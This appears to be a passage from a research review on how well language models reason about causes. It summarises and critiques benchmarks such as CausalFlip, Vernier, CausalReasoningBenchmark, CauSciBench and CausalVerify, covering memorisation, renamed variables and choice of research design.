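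Generated tasks make the strictest version of the claim even harder to defend. RLCausal uses new probabilities in its test questions, so a model that calculates the right answers cannot have remembered them. The prompt also supplies the causal graph, so the theorem is no obstacle. One could still defend a weaker version of the claim, that the model has learned a procedure but not when to use it.

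Recalling causal facts can be useful, but it is a different skill from the reasoning that generated tasks are meant to train. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out that a model that only remembers scientific facts could fill in the known parts of a new causal graph. Zečević and colleagues also suggest using language models as a "head start". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes between knowing from experience that a hot stove burns and reaching a conclusion by the formal rules of causal inference. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that learning to predict the next word leaves models mostly dependent on familiar causal knowledge.

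A model may be unable to use a fact it saw in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no sign that memorised sentences helped models classify causal relations. The weakest models gave almost equal probability to all four possible answers.

### CausalFlip: similar questions with opposite answers

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, try to make reliance on similar wording fail. They write pairs of questions about the same three events, with opposite answers. These two pairs follow their templates, in slightly simpler wording:

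| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? | No |
| Does the monsoon season increase umbrella sales and traffic jams? | Yes |
| Does more typing practice increase typing speed during city budget week? | Yes |
| Does city budget week increase typing practice and typing speed? | No |

The monsoon is a common cause of the other two events, while budget week has no effect on typing. The form of the question alone therefore doesn't predict the answer. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would always be wrong.

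Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.2-3B in three ways. The first used only the answers. The second, "explicit" training, added a written reasoning step before each answer. The third, "implicit" training, began with the same step, but the researchers gradually stopped training the model to write it, starting with the step's first words. They also repeated the explicit and implicit training with an irrelevant passage inserted before the reasoning step. Each test set has 1,000 questions.

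| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Explicit | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Implicit | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Explicit, irrelevant passage | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Implicit, irrelevant passage | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

The answer-only model scored about the same as the untrained model, so it seems to have learned very little. Wang and colleagues conclude that it relied on similar wording, but a model that did so consistently would score close to zero.

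Similar wording in the training and test questions may also explain part of the gains from written reasoning. For the umbrella type of pair, the reasoning step is a fixed sentence stating that no causal path leads from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third closes the backdoor path. Both questions in a pair appear to share this sentence. If so, the model can learn from the training question which sentence goes with umbrella sales, then reuse it for the test question.

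The choice of events allows another shortcut. In the typing pair, one event is unrelated to the other two, and the chain and collider sets also have pairs like this. A model could get the answer from the form of the question and the fact that budget week is out of place, without working out the direction of any arrow. The questions never state the causal graph, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned about monsoons and typing. Using invented events and stating the arrows would prevent this.

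The irrelevant passage lowered the explicit model's score by 16 points on average and the implicit model's by 9. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that implicit training depends less on wording. However, implicit training drops the earliest words first, and the irrelevant passage comes at the beginning, so the method would soon stop teaching the model to write that passage, regardless of what the model had learned about causes.

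### What happens when the names change

Many of the models trained on Corr2Cause failed when the variables were renamed, and replacing names with symbols lowered scores on CLadder. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) asks whether the problem inside the model is that the version with symbols lacks information the model needs, or that the model has the information but fails to use it as it does when given names.

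In one experiment, Yu gave Qwen2.5-7B CLadder questions in their original form and in a version with symbols. Yu then copied the model's internal state at the end of the original prompt into its processing of the version with symbols, about four-fifths of the way through the network. The model gave the same answer as it had to the original 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from a different, randomly chosen question. This shows that the copied state largely determines the answer, but because that state came from the original, it doesn't show that the model's processing of the version with symbols already contained the same information.

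In a second test of that question, Yu trained a simple classifier to identify a story's variable names from the model's internal state on the original version, then applied it to the version with symbols. The classifier was right 48.0% of the time, so the remaining words still revealed much of the story. One question about an alarm, for instance, kept the words "ringing" and "silent".

Yu then fine-tuned the model on both versions of 1,500 questions, with a penalty for answering the two versions differently. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with symbols. Most of the benefit came from including both versions rather than from the penalty. Training only on the originals widened the accuracy gap between the two versions from 8.0 to 9.5 points.

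After training, the classifier could identify the names from the symbolic version 69.5% of the time. Yu takes this as evidence that the model had the information all along and that training changed how the model used it. Alternatively, the model may have got better at recognising the story from leftover words and recalling its usual answer. Doing this is often enough to answer questions correctly in CLadder's easy version, and Yu's test questions came from the same source as the training questions. Yu also cautions that closing the gap does not prove deeper causal understanding.

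The effect carried over only partly to two benchmarks of everyday causes and consequences. The gap between names and symbols fell from 34.0 to 24.8 points on CRASS and from 23.0 to 18.8 on e-CARE. Those questions usually depend on facts about the things they name, so a person would also do worse if symbols replaced the names. The remaining gap is therefore not necessarily a failure of reasoning.

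### Training on random letters

Gui and Ji use GPT-4o mini to replace the events in each question with placeholders, which they then replace with random capital letters. They train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the converted questions with SFT and convert the test questions the same way. Because the letters change from question to question, the model cannot learn to associate a particular name with a particular answer.

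They tested this on CLadder and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, using both familiar events and implausible combinations of events. These are the results when the training data included worked reasoning:

| Training examples | Events shown as | PrOntoQA, familiar | PrOntoQA, implausible | CLadder, familiar | CLadder, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original names | 99.5% | 70.8% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
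| 100 | Random letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| 90% of the data | Original names | 100.0% | 74.0% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| 90% of the data | Random letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.6% |

In the logic tests, the model relied on familiar names, and replacing them with letters mostly removed that reliance. On CLadder, the model trained with the original names did no worse on implausible events, and using letters slightly lowered scores when there was plenty of training data. Using letters also cannot remove CLadder's numerical shortcuts. With 100 examples, it raised CLadder scores by 8 to 9 points, but GPT-4o mini had already interpreted part of the text for the smaller model.

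### Learning an invented world from observations

Researchers can also control what a model could remember by teaching it facts about an invented world, as in *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026). A program generates a causal graph with true-or-false variables and rules, then writes examples of what happens in that world. The researchers fine-tune language models on these examples and test them on simple predictions and on association and intervention questions.

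This resembles how models learn about the real world more closely than RLCausal does, because the model must build up its knowledge from many separate texts. The models learned individual causal rules and could handle a changed distribution of cases if the training data included some examples from it. But they struggled to combine rules into new causal chains. A model might learn, for example, that a switch starts a pump and that the pump fills a tank, yet fail to predict that turning on the switch will fill the tank. The models also struggled with new kinds of scenario and with applying what they had learned to related tasks.

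The researchers conclude that the models stored local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole world. The failure may not be specific to causal facts, since a model could have similar trouble combining any facts it learned separately. Repeating the test with non-causal facts, such as who is taller than whom, would help test this explanation.

### Causal graphs that models have memorised

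Recall also affects tests that use well-known causal graphs. Asia and Cancer are small medical examples that have been public for decades. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether models such as GPT-4 remember them. In one test, they gave only the graph's name and asked for its variables. In another, they gave the name and the variables and asked for the arrows. These are the F1 scores:

| Graph | Variables, from the name | Arrows, from the name and variables |
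|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Each of four newer graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Listing a graph's variables is better evidence of memory than getting its arrows right. Nobody could work out from the name "Asia" which medical variables that graph contains, but a model might get the arrows right from general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

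The newer graphs come from recent research on Alzheimer's disease, COVID-19 and bus delays. The scores of zero on these graphs probably understate what models know. A method that builds graphs from a language model's knowledge reached an F1 of 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, so at least some of its arrows can be inferred from the variables. The same method scored 0.93 on the Asia graph. Memory may explain much of that difference, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder to guess. Five experts drew substantially different versions of it, and the final graph kept the arrows that at least two of them agreed on. Using the language model's graph as a starting point for the PC algorithm raised the score to 0.67, which supports the view that recalled knowledge is useful alongside data.

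Other datasets may be less affected. *DMCD* (2026), which also combines a language model's suggestions with statistical tests, checks whether the model had memorised its benchmarks. The researchers asked the model to complete sentences from the original papers and to identify the papers from the variables, and found no sign that it could do either. They note that variable names can still give strong hints about the arrows.

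### Choosing a research design

In real research, important confounders may be missing from the data. Researchers often get around this by finding a comparison that those confounders don't bias. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes the question of whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. Comparing voters with non-voters would mislead, because people interested in politics vote more often in both elections. But a campaign had randomly sent some households letters encouraging them to vote, so researchers can compare households that were sent letters with those that weren't.

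Suppose the letters raised turnout by 10 percentage points in the first election and by 2 points in the next. If the letters affected turnout in the second election only by getting people to vote in the first, then voting in the first raised turnout in the second by 2/10, or 20 percentage points, among the people the letters persuaded. The letters are an instrumental variable. The calculation is easy, but someone has to notice that the letters make it possible and judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

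Sawarni and colleagues collected 174 such questions from 73 research papers, mostly in political science, and three textbooks. The model receives the data and a description of the study, and must name the research design, list the variables and any necessary adjustments, state what kind of effect the design measures, and estimate the effect. GPT-5.3 chose the right design for 81.0% of questions but got the whole specification right for only 37.9%.

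| Design | Questions | Right design | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences: compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity: compare cases just above and below a cutoff | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Adjustment for observed variables | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% |

(The remaining question was about a randomised trial, and the model got it fully right.)

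Some of these failures involve mismatched labels. On 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the result a "local average treatment effect", where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Researchers often use "local" for effects measured at a cutoff, so the mismatch is weak evidence of a causal mistake. But many failed answers contained more than one kind of error, so accepting the label would not make all 28 right.

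The low score on adjustment arose because GPT-5.3 described a study of home visits to infants as a randomised trial in all 24 cases where it chose the wrong design. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. But the original study was a randomised trial, and researchers later removed some of the treated children to make the data resemble an observational study. The model may have relied on recall of the original study instead of using the altered version, which required adjustment.

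Other errors are clearly about causal reasoning. In 42 of the 108 failed answers, the model left out variables it needed to adjust for. In a study of how sisters affect men's views on gender roles, the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 missed the instrument and proposed ordinary adjustment.

Despite these errors, 83.3% of its estimates fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. A reward based on that test would often have gone to an estimate with a faulty specification. The gap between the share of estimates that passed and the share of specifications that were correct is large, although some of the faults were only in the labels and some studies have wide intervals that are easy to hit.

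In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues test models on synthetic scenarios, textbook examples and real studies. GPT-5-mini's average F1 for choosing the right method was 81.8 on the synthetic scenarios and 82.0 on the textbook examples, but only 54.0 on the real studies. The real studies had more variables, needed more data preparation and used more complex designs. On these studies, four OpenAI models identified the outcome at least 92% of the time but chose the right adjustment variables only about half the time. A good score on synthetic scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will handle real research.

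### Synthetic twins of real studies

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) combines real studies with answers that a program can check. For each of 23 papers, it provides a "synthetic twin", a generated dataset with the same research design as the original study. The model first reads about the real study and commits to a design. It then writes code to apply that design to the twin, and a program compares the result with a reference estimate.

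Across nine models, the models got both the estimate and its standard error right 15.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model's design with the correct one, this rose to 51.5%. The replacement also specified details such as how to calculate the standard error, so the gain did not come from the better design alone.

A separate test used 100 synthetic datasets. Of the 426 programs that ran without error, 15.5% failed to produce an acceptable estimate, even though the test allowed estimates to be off by up to 50%. By a keyword check, the model's text stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of cases where the estimate was acceptable and 60.0% of cases where it was not, so a yes-or-no reward based on such a check would often accept wrong estimates.

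All three benchmarks tested general-purpose models. No published study appears to have used real studies like these to test a model trained on synthetic causal tasks, such as those in RLCausal or CauGym. Such training would probably help only modestly, because RLVR on RLCausal mainly improved long calculations. Ordinary statistical software already does those calculations in real research, while current models have more trouble choosing the design and the adjustment variables. Synthetic twins could provide training tasks that include those choices, because they preserve the design problem and have answers a program can check.
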